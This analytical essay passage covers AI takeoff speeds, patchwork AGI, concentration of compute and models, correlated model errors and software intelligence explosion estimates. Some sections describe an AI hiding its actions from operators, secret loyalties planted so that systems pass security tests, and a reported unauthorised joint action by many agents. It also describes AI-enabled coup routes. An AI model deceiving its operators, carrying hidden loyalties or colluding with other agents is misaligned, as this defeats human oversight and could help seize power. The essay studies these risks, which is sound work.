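Hanson had expected software copies of human brains to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, but machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying. Scott Alexander suggests in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that this made Hanson's position less relevant and that Christiano took over as the leading defender of gradual progress.

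In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. He chose this definition partly to show that a "slow" takeoff means more change before superintelligence arrives.

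He argues that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse one would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would. Whoever then built the better system would face rivals that already had something close to it, so their advantage would be much smaller than if it had appeared in the world of 2018.

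Christiano argues that technologies usually improve fairly steadily at whatever people are trying to improve, so AI should too, if developers work directly on making it useful. His argument doesn't require intelligence to consist of thousands of modules, and he thinks Hanson's more detailed claims distract from the strongest part of the case.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in an online discussion, transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that there is nearly always a slightly worse version, but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. For example, an hour before the Chicago pile first sustained a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little new technique to what already existed, yet its play broke the previous trend. Yudkowsky also couldn't think of an earlier company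 that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

Strategy can also create this kind of threshold. Suppose one AI can hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators, and a slightly better one can hide everything. The first has reason to behave because it would expect to be caught. The second might misbehave, even though its abilities are nearly the same, and the operators might see no warning of this in the first one's behaviour.

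Yudkowsky cites the chimpanzee, which he thinks has at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so the skill appeared as a side effect, and side effects can increase suddenly. AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so he argued that they would find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replied that the change from ape to human took rather few new genes. He concluded that a small change in design must be able to open up many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers might come across such a change too.

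I think Yudkowsky has the stronger logic in this exchange, since a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't guarantee that engineering will be smooth. But a sudden jump in what AI can do would favour one project only if that project made the jump well before the others. When several companies train similar models on a similar scale, two or three of them may make the jump within the same year.

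They also disagreed about the economy. Yudkowsky didn't expect weaker systems to transform it, because regulation and slow institutions would get in the way. He noted that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so a faster designer would save almost no time. He mainly expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. So far there is some evidence for both views. AI has become a very large business well before superintelligence, as Christiano would expect, but world growth has not visibly moved outside its old range.

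Gradual progress can still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs and AI that could do all of them. He gave a 10 per cent chance that the change would take less than three months and a 20 per cent chance that it would take more than ten years, but warned that his numbers weren't robust. Christiano's slow takeoff would also last only a few years. His argument is about the speed and smoothness of progress, so it doesn't rule out a large state using a modest lead to win a war, which he has granted might happen.

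### The DeepMind group's patchwork

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most concrete version of the idea that capability will stay spread among many systems. They expect demand for cheap, specialised agents to lead to patchwork AGI.

Tomašev and his colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial analysis report that is too hard for any single agent:

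- Agent A is the orchestrator. It divides up the job and gives each part to a suitable agent.
- Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
- Agent C specialises in reading documents, and takes figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
- Agent D can run code. It uses C's figures and the market news to analyse trends.

Finally, Agent A combines the results into a summary. The group can do financial analysis though no single agent can, and if the agents came from four suppliers, no supplier would have built a financial analyst.

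Agents specialise partly because of their scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and sets the order of its steps. Scaffolding that suits one field often makes an agent worse at others. Agents need a common way to exchange requests if they are to work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent are early standards for this, and Tomašev and his colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

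The patchwork might form slowly as agents gained skills, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator, since agents could look up one another's skills in a directory or buy them in a market. Some members could be people. If the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow expert jobs or physical work, the researchers would still count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

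How soon any of this happens depends on what it costs to connect agents and to replace human work with theirs. If connecting agents stays expensive, few will be connected, and general intelligence may not emerge from the network. If common standards make connecting them almost free, the network could grow faster than people can make it safe. The early stages may disappoint, as they did with electricity and computers, because firms first had to spend heavily on reorganising, and measured productivity fell before it rose.

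A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise because nobody would release it as a product, so there would be no pre-release testing as there can be for a single model, and there may be no clear moment when it arrives. Tomašev and his colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members could solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general. A network that only produced financial reports would fail this test. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can do, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also map communication between agents and look for stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information, which the paper calls "intelligence cores". If general ability grew gradually, the trend would be more informative than any threshold. This monitoring would require somebody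 to see traffic between many companies' agents, and at present each company sees mostly its own.

An obvious objection to the example is that one agent could do the whole job, since several current models can search the web, read filings and run code without agents B, C and D. The paper also relies on individual models being weak, and part of its evidence is out of date. It notes that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has since put the length of task that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time at 16 hours or more.

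Tomašev and his colleagues argue that even if frontier models became much cheaper, a custom model might still be slightly cheaper. That may be true of a job that a company runs a million times aday, but for an occasional report, a slight saving would hardly justify the work of finding and connecting four agents. The agents may also not be independent of each other. They mention that the agents could be copies of one base model, which would make them less likely to work against each other. Agents A to D would then be one company's model with four sets of instructions.

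The group calls the patchwork a "highly plausible" route to AGI and says that AGI "may initially emerge" in this way. It argues that safety researchers have neglected this possibility, and it proposes safeguards for markets in which agents trade with each other. It doesn't argue that a single general system is improbable, and the word "initially" allows for one to come later.

### Meeting all the conditions at once

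The single-winner argument looks weaker when we consider how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose one project builds the first AI able to do AI research by itself, and its nearest rival is six months behind. Developers now commonly need three to six months to train a new frontier model, so the leader would complete only one or two rounds of improvement before the rival began its first. To win outright, the leader would need an enormous gain from each round. After that, if both improved by the same percentage each month, the leader would stay the same multiple ahead, and if returns diminished, the rival would start to close the gap.

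The leader would also have to turn its advantage into control over its rivals within the same few months. That probably rules out winning elections, and perhaps also earning enough to buy up the world's supply of computer chips. It would need a quicker method, such as breaking into the other projects' computers and sabotaging their work. New chips and power supplies would still take months or years to arrive, however clever the AI was.

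A single winner therefore needs some combination of a long lead, steep returns, short rounds of improvement and a quick way of turning capability into power. A project that is weak on one of these has to be exceptional on the others. Slow rounds might not matter to a project with a five-year lead, and a week's lead might be enough if each round took an hour. In a close race between companies that take months to train each model, the winner would need exceptionally steep returns and an exceptionally quick way of turning capability into power.

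This is only a weak reason to doubt that there will be a single winner. The evidence for diminishing returns is indirect. Each further equal reduction in a model's errors takes a multiple of the previous resources, but nobody has yet measured what happens when AI does all the research. An AI might also improve without waiting months for a new model to be trained, by learning new skills as it worked, as people do, or by rewriting its own scaffolding in hours. A leader might even win gradually, by growing a little faster than its rivals each year, unless they joined forces to contain it.

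Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers on how likely one system or project is to dominate. The individual estimates are hard to compare because they are for different events. Kokotajlo's and Hanson's, for example, are far apart but compatible. Kokotajlo's 30 per cent or more, from 2019, was for a single project or AI gaining the ability to take over the world even if takeoff was gradual. Hanson's "much less than one percent" was for a sudden takeoff by an AI whose goals had changed without its owners noticing.

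Today's close race has probably influenced opinion, but it doesn't settle whether there will be a single winner. More people assumed there would be one when OpenAI was clearly ahead, and more have come to expect many comparable systems now that several companies are nearly level. Someone who expects a single winner would also expect a close race beforehand, because winning would be so valuable. The two views lead to different predictions only once AI can do most of the work of improving AI.

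## The case that many systems will still answer to a few people or firms

The third view is that a few people may end up controlling AI systems, however many there are. This could happen whether takeoff is fast or slow, and whether or not one model outclasses the rest, because control depends on who can instruct the systems, retrain them or switch them off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence separately from takeover by a misaligned AI. Better alignment wouldn't remove the danger of takeover by controllers and might increase it, because a system that reliably did what its controller wanted would also help that controller seize power.

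### Coups that need very few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that every past ruler, even a dictator, has needed soldiers to fight, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of them could refuse, go on strike or reveal a plot. Advanced AI could do all of these jobs, so a plotter would no longer need these people's cooperation.

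A head of state could do this openly. Military AI has to take orders from somebody, and the commander-in-chief is an obvious choice. The danger is that the systems would obey illegal orders that some human soldiers would refuse. Davidson and his colleagues expect armies to be cautious about weapons that work without people, but think military competition could push governments to deploy them before adequate safeguards exist. Similar systems in government offices could watch citizens, censor them and pursue the ruler's opponents. After a coup, strikes would lose much of their force because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even use AI to replace the supporters who had helped.

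The head of an AI company has no such authority over an army, but might be able to plant a secret loyalty in the systems the army buys. Such a system would follow the official rules and pass its security tests until it had an opportunity to act for the person who planted the loyalty. Once AI did most of the work of building new AI, the system could pass its loyalty on to its successors, and there would be fewer human engineers to notice. If ten ministries each bought the same model, all ten copies would be secretly loyal to the same person.

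Company executives or senior officials might also keep the most capable system for themselves, perhaps on grounds of security. They could then use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people or break into computers, with no human staff who might report them. They wouldn't need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A group with exceptional hacking ability might also take over robots the army already used. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties easier to plant and harder for others to find.

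These routes depend on a technological lead to different degrees. Exclusive access gives little advantage if a competitor sells something nearly as good three months later. A secret loyalty requires the developer's systems to be good enough for armies to buy, though not necessarily the best. A president who openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI does not need any developer to have a lead, and could buy second-best systems from several companies. So even if Hanson's and Christiano's arguments against a runaway leader are right, they do not rule out this last route.

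None of this has happened, and much of it would require machines that don't yet exist, especially robots that can replace soldiers in most of their work. A plotter would also run the serious risk of turning a human takeover into an AI takeover. If they removed the people able to check the AI systems, and the systems turned out to be misaligned, nobody would be left to stop the systems. This is a good reason for would-be dictators to hesitate, but not all of them would recognise it.

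### What rulers have needed from the ruled

Dean Ball, whom Agenda Pública (2026) introduces as OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures, makes the same argument about states in general, even where there is no plot. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal essay that OpenAI published in August, Ball (2026) describes the modern state as the result of long bargaining between the owners of wealth, the holders of political power and the people. The people had a place in the bargain because the state could not work without soldiers and police to supply its force, officials to carry out its decisions, and taxpayers willing to fund them.

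Ball thinks AI could remove each kind of dependence. Autonomous machines could supply force at home and abroad, software could do most of the officials' work, and the state could collect its revenue from the output of data centres rather than from people's work. Rulers might then not need to bargain with the population at all, and Ball warns that people could lose their influence this way even while they still voted.

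States that live on oil are a partial comparison for Ball's future state, since their governments can do without much of the tax that other governments rely on. But they still need people to guard the wells and run the ministries, and Ball's state would need far fewer. This kind of wealth also doesn't determine how a country is governed, since Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them.

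A state's need for human cooperation limits its rulers, because a ruler who loses the support of enough soldiers and officials usually falls. But this need has never guaranteed freedom. Conscript armies have served brutal governments, and millions of people have paid taxes to rulers they hated. Ball is right that automation could weaken the limit on rulers, but it would also make the state depend on chips, electricity and the companies that maintain its models. Until machines could supply all of these, the state would need the cooperation of a few firms in place of millions of citizens, so it is important to know who those firms are.

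### Who owns the chips and the models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. It measures computing power in the usual unit, the "H100-equivalent", which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

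Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, and their share has been falling. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but closing much of the gap would take millions of chips.

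The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that train the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. For use rather than ownership, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

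| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were too close to tell which was ahead. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI thinks these developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI's share was about 10 to 15 per cent. The rest of the world's AI computing power does other jobs, such as choosing advertisements and posts for Meta's users or running models for cloud customers.

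The use of computing power is therefore spread more widely than its ownership. A cloud company can cut off a developer that rents its chips, but it doesn't control what the developer's model does. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind, and SpaceXAI's parent company now rents some to both Anthropic and Google. Such arrangements give each company some power over the others, which could restrain a company that tried to act alone or make it easier for a few companies to act together.

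The earlier stages of production are even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of total AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for AI. This position gives TSMC little power to rule, because it doesn't decide how others use its chips, but TSMC or a government that could control its exports could do a great deal to obstruct AI development by withholding them.

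The models come from a somewhat wider group. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies produced 87 on their own and universities one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. By country, the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, and a minor release counts as much as a major one, so these numbers aren't market shares. Sales are less even, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

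These companies can have political influence without using force. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that AI is becoming how citizens read, deliberate, remember and decide, and that a small number of private firms are in effect writing its rules. A change to one popular model's instructions could alter what hundreds of millions of people read about an election.

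The five largest owners of computing power form an oligopoly, and oligopolists often compete hard with each other. But all five are American, so a single government has legal authority over more than 70 per cent of the world's supply. A president who could direct those companies in an emergency, or through one of the proposed national AI projects, would control far more computing power than any of their chief executives does. Control may therefore pass most easily from a few owners to a single controller through a government, without any company having to defeat the others.

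### Whether many agents make many judgements

Evans and colleagues hope that AI systems with different owners will check each other. These checks would be of little use if the systems all made the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to test how far models differ. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

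When two models in the smaller set both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In the larger set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

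The pattern is even stronger in a narrower field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a perfect way of choosing among them would have achieved that score. A majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because the models that were wrong sometimes outvoted those that were right.

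Exam questions may exaggerate how much models' errors overlap. A tempting wrong option will mislead many people too, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will all lose the mark for giving the right answer. Forecasts of real events avoid the problem of mistaken answer keys. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors always rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after removing those whose answers the models might have seen in training. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

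Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, with no shared tendency to guess too high or too low, and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the original error variance, a measure of how far forecasts typically miss. For three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77, 85 per cent remains, compared with 47 per cent for three people with a correlation of 0.2. Asking three AI companies for a forecast is therefore only slightly better than asking one. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research on other forecasts. A truly surprising event will also make almost everyone wrong in the same direction.

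Shared errors also affect people who never use the models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms had used one model, 75 per cent would have got none, because every firm would have had the same list. Variety among models therefore helped a great deal, but their rankings were still far from independent. Some of the overlap was probably reasonable, since 20 careful human recruiters would also agree that certain people were unsuited to the job.

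The results for AI examiners are more worrying for anyone who wants AI systems to audit each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The inflation was sometimes especially large for models from the same company. A labour department's AI might therefore miss the faults in a hiring system that the department most needed it to find.

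Agents can make correlated errors without communicating or having a plan, but to collude they must coordinate for a purpose their operators haven't approved. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together without authorisation. Those agents all came from one developer, so the incident is only weak evidence about whether agents from competing developers would do the same. It does show that separate agents can't be relied on to restrain each other simply because there are many of them.

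### What might keep power divided

Competition between owners is the most obvious safeguard. According to Stanford HAI, a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, briefly matched the best American one in February 2025, and Anthropic's leading model was ahead by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Ball, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), writes that developers have a few months after a release to earn high margins before competitors catch up, and that investors in data centres are counting on customers all over the world. The need for that income discourages exclusive access.

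Competition between firms gives much less protection against a government that wants obedient systems. People can't switch police forces the way they can switch chatbots. If one supplier refused to build systems that put a president's orders above the law, the government could turn to a competitor that needed the contract. Having more suppliers would make it easier to find one that agreed. Competition between countries may be a better check, because a government can't give orders to another country's companies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between them. This check is fairly weak at present because the American share of computing power is so large.

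Laws could require military and government AI to refuse illegal orders from anyone. Such a system might be harder to corrupt than a human officer, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But somebody has to be able to update it, and whoever controls the updates could remove the refusal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want independent checks for secret loyalties, closer government oversight of AI projects, and rules against misuse inside the companies. Ball suggests that when an AI system's action seriously affects bystanders' safety or property, investigators should be able to trace it to a responsible person or organisation. He also borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for laws with no means of enforcement. If judges and legislators depended on automated police to carry out their decisions, a ruler who controlled the police could ignore them.

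Open-weight models would reduce the owners' control. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model, and nobody can withdraw copies that people already have. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were available through an online interface that the developer controls, which was the most common form of release. Open weights without restrictions on use were the second most common.

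Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects that restricting access for safety leaves a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough money to compete, but not openness at any cost. The commons would need money because even free models require expensive chips. A university with one thousandth of Google's computing power could run the same model, but only about one thousandth as many copies. Ball warns against spreading dangerous capabilities so widely that any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of others. He wants neither a few companies nor every individual to have that kind of power.

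Using models from different developers does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. In the smaller of the two sets of models that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher agreed with others about 5 points more. In the larger set, which consisted of open models, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared base design about 8. If the best models keep becoming more alike as they improve, buying from several companies will do less and less to prevent shared mistakes.

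Using several AI suppliers could still prevent a secret takeover, because models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily obey the same people. For this reason, Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Two suppliers' models might both give an army the wrong answer on the same point of law, but a plotter inside one company would not control the other company's systems. The precaution wouldn't help if the plotter were the head of state and both sets of systems took orders from the same office.

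## Whether a small lead grows faster than rivals catch up

A lead of a few months matters little while AI improves slowly, but could matter enormously if AI improved very fast. If two projects follow the same path, with the leader ahead by a time *L* and capability doubling every *D*, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times its rival's. For a four-month lead, that factor is 2 if capability doubles every four months, 16 if every month, and more than 100,000 if every week.

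Recent progress has been close to the slowest of these cases. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses METR's figures, which show that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. At the faster pace, a four-month lead means that the leader's AI can do tasks nearly twice as long as its rival's can. But the formula applies only to what the doubling time measures, which here is task length, and doubling that doesn't double a company's income or a state's military strength.

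If the leader stays a fixed number of months ahead and capability doubles at a constant rate, the leader's capability remains the same multiple of a rival's. That multiple grows only if the doubling time shrinks by a larger proportion than the lead does. For example, if progress became twice as fast, a rival four months behind would have to get within two months of the leader to keep the multiple the same.

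Only some ways of catching up would speed up along with AI research. Engineers change jobs and spies copy files at human speed, which is why Kokotajlo expected leaks to increase only slightly. But a rival's own AI could rediscover the leader's ideas more quickly, and a rival can also train its model on a better model's answers, as OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing. If the leader sold access to its newest model, a rival could use it to help build the next one, without having paid for the generations in between. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best model for its own staff, but it would lose those sales.

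### Returns to software research

Whether doubling times shrink depends largely on the returns to software research, written *r*. Research makes AI software more efficient, so the same chips do more useful work. The value of *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done to date doubles.

Better software doesn't create more human researchers, but it does let the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* is 1, a project that doubles its total research makes its software twice as efficient and can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, which the larger workforce finishes in the same time. If *r* is 2, the workforce grows fourfold and needs only half the time. If *r* is 0.5, it grows by about 41 per cent, and the next doubling takes about 41 per cent longer. Progress therefore accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows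 when it is below.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, express this as a formula in which each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. *p* is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work or if extra thinking achieves little without extra experiments.

The table below applies the formula to a leader and a rival four months apart. The first doubling takes four months, so the leader starts out twice as advanced as its rival. The table assumes that *p* is 1, which makes the changes in speed as large as possible.

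| *r* | Leader's software is 1,000 times better after | Leader's multiple at that point | Leader's software is 1,000,000 times better after | Leader's multiple at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 years | 1.15 | 55 years | 1.02 |
| 1 | 3.3 years | 2 | 6.7 years | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2.1 years | 6 | 2.8 years | 86 |

With an *r* of 1.2, the leader takes about two years to go from twice its rival's level to six times, and then pulls away within months. A rival that noticed what was happening would have a long time to react before the gap became overwhelming. With an *r* of 0.8, the leader stays four months ahead, but that lead soon hardly matters.

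Several researchers have tried to estimate *r*. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast software improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers grew. They found that software was probably improving faster, which implies an *r* above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* separately for language models and computer vision, and Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho used the history of computer chess. Tadepalli brings these results together and adds a new estimate.

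| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Mainly computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

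Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Tadepalli's figure comes from two growth rates. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, so efficiency grew slightly faster than research effort. The two rates cover different periods, and the sources for the first disagree by a factor of more than ten. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate relies on weak data and poorly specified models, and that targeted experiments would be the best way to improve it.

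Tadepalli also argues that a high *r* is not enough while people still do part of the research. AI must both become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and learn new ones quickly. Otherwise, the remaining human tasks would eventually hold up progress, or the same chips would have to cover more and more work. He tried 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the unknown quantities, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this share isn't a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the combinations.

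### The jump when AI takes over the research

The feedback loop might matter less to a close race than the sudden speedup when the leader first automates its research. Davidson and Houlden simulate a company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that its software would then improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as software did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

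That increase alone could make a small lead much larger. Davidson and Houlden assume that better software accounts for half of recent AI progress, which means software becomes about 3.2 times as efficient each year, doubling about every seven months. If software progress became eight times as fast, efficiency would double every 27 days. A leader that automated its research four months before its rival would make its software more than 20 times as efficient before the rival's speed-up began. That gain is equivalent to about sixteen months of recent AI progress from software and hardware combined. The leader would gain this advantage even if *r* were exactly 1, though the advantage would later shrink if *r* were below 1.

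A one-month head start would have far less effect, because the leader's software would become only about twice as efficient before its rival automated too. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the length of the lead at the moment of automation. A lead that seems unimportant in the chatbot market might matter much more if gained just before then.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that there is about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of AI progress happening within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years' progress. For the same progress within four months, their estimates are about 40 and 10 per cent. Three years separated GPT-2, whose text often became incoherent, from the first version of ChatGPT. If three years of progress happened in four months, a rival four months behind would be using AI that trailed the leader's by about that much. But these estimates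 are for a company that never pauses to check whether its new systems are safe or legal.

Davidson and Houlden don't expect thirty years of progress within one year unless somebody finds a radically new way to build AI. They also expect software to reach fundamental limits eventually. They guess that its efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after full automation, with progress slowing near the limit. The gap between the leader and its rival would widen for a time, then close as the leader slowed down while the rival was still improving quickly. By then the leader might have used its advantage to do something its rival could not undo.

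*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls its estimates a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little faith in the exact numbers. A reader on the web forum LessWrong pointed out that half the inputs to one of the estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That criticism of the percentages is fair, but the calculation is still useful for showing which quantities matter, and companies could partly measure the size of the first jump before they automated everything.

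### Experiments, chips and training runs

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might produce a million proposals but be able to test only a few thousand. If so, adding more researchers or making them smarter would help much less than the simple version of the feedback loop suggests.

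Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far thinking can replace computing power in AI research, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is high, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. If it is close to zero, a laboratory needs thinking and computing power in fixed proportions, much as a haulage firm needs a driver for each lorry.

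Their two models gave opposite answers. In the first, computing power and research labour were good substitutes, so AI could speed up its own development without many more chips. The second accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models. In that model, the elasticity of substitution between the two was close to zero, so extra research labour achieved little without more computing power. Data on wages and on computing power for research were scarce, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the findings inconclusive.

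Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so extra thinking always helps, but by less and less. Their forecasts would be too high if Whitfill and Wu's second model were right. Tadepalli leaves computing power for experiments out of his model, so his 49 per cent figure doesn't account for one of the main reasons progress might fail to accelerate.

Forethought replies that better software has repeatedly reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments over time. This would help much less if small experiments didn't reliably show whether an idea will work in a large model, and researchers had to test every important idea in a nearly full-sized one. AI companies already use a lot of computing power for testing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024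 went on the final training of models it released, while the rest went on experiments and other training.

The total number of chips may also limit how much new ideas help. In a study that both Tadepalli and Cunningham's group cite, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits grow with model size produced a 2,700-fold gain, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 from everything else. Software progress might therefore soon slow for a project that could not build larger models.

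Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have found so many innovations suited to large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for innovations that help models of the existing size. Nobody knows how many such innovations there are, because researchers have had little reason to look for them.

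If computing power turns out to be the main limit, a few months' lead in software would matter less and the number of chips would matter more. One project could still dominate if a company or government controlled far more chips than the rest. But data centres take a long time to build and are harder to hide than ideas.

Long training runs are another obstacle. Forethought argues that companies could shorten the runs as software improved. A project whose training methods became twice as efficient could train a better AI in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, so shortening the runs would use up some of the progress. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their model, their broad conclusions stayed the same.

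### How much AI speeds up AI research so far

AI companies already use AI for much of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code, to copying short pieces from a chatbot, to using agents that could edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about Anthropic's account, reports that Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the coding agent Claude Code came out, and that each person produces about eight times as much code.

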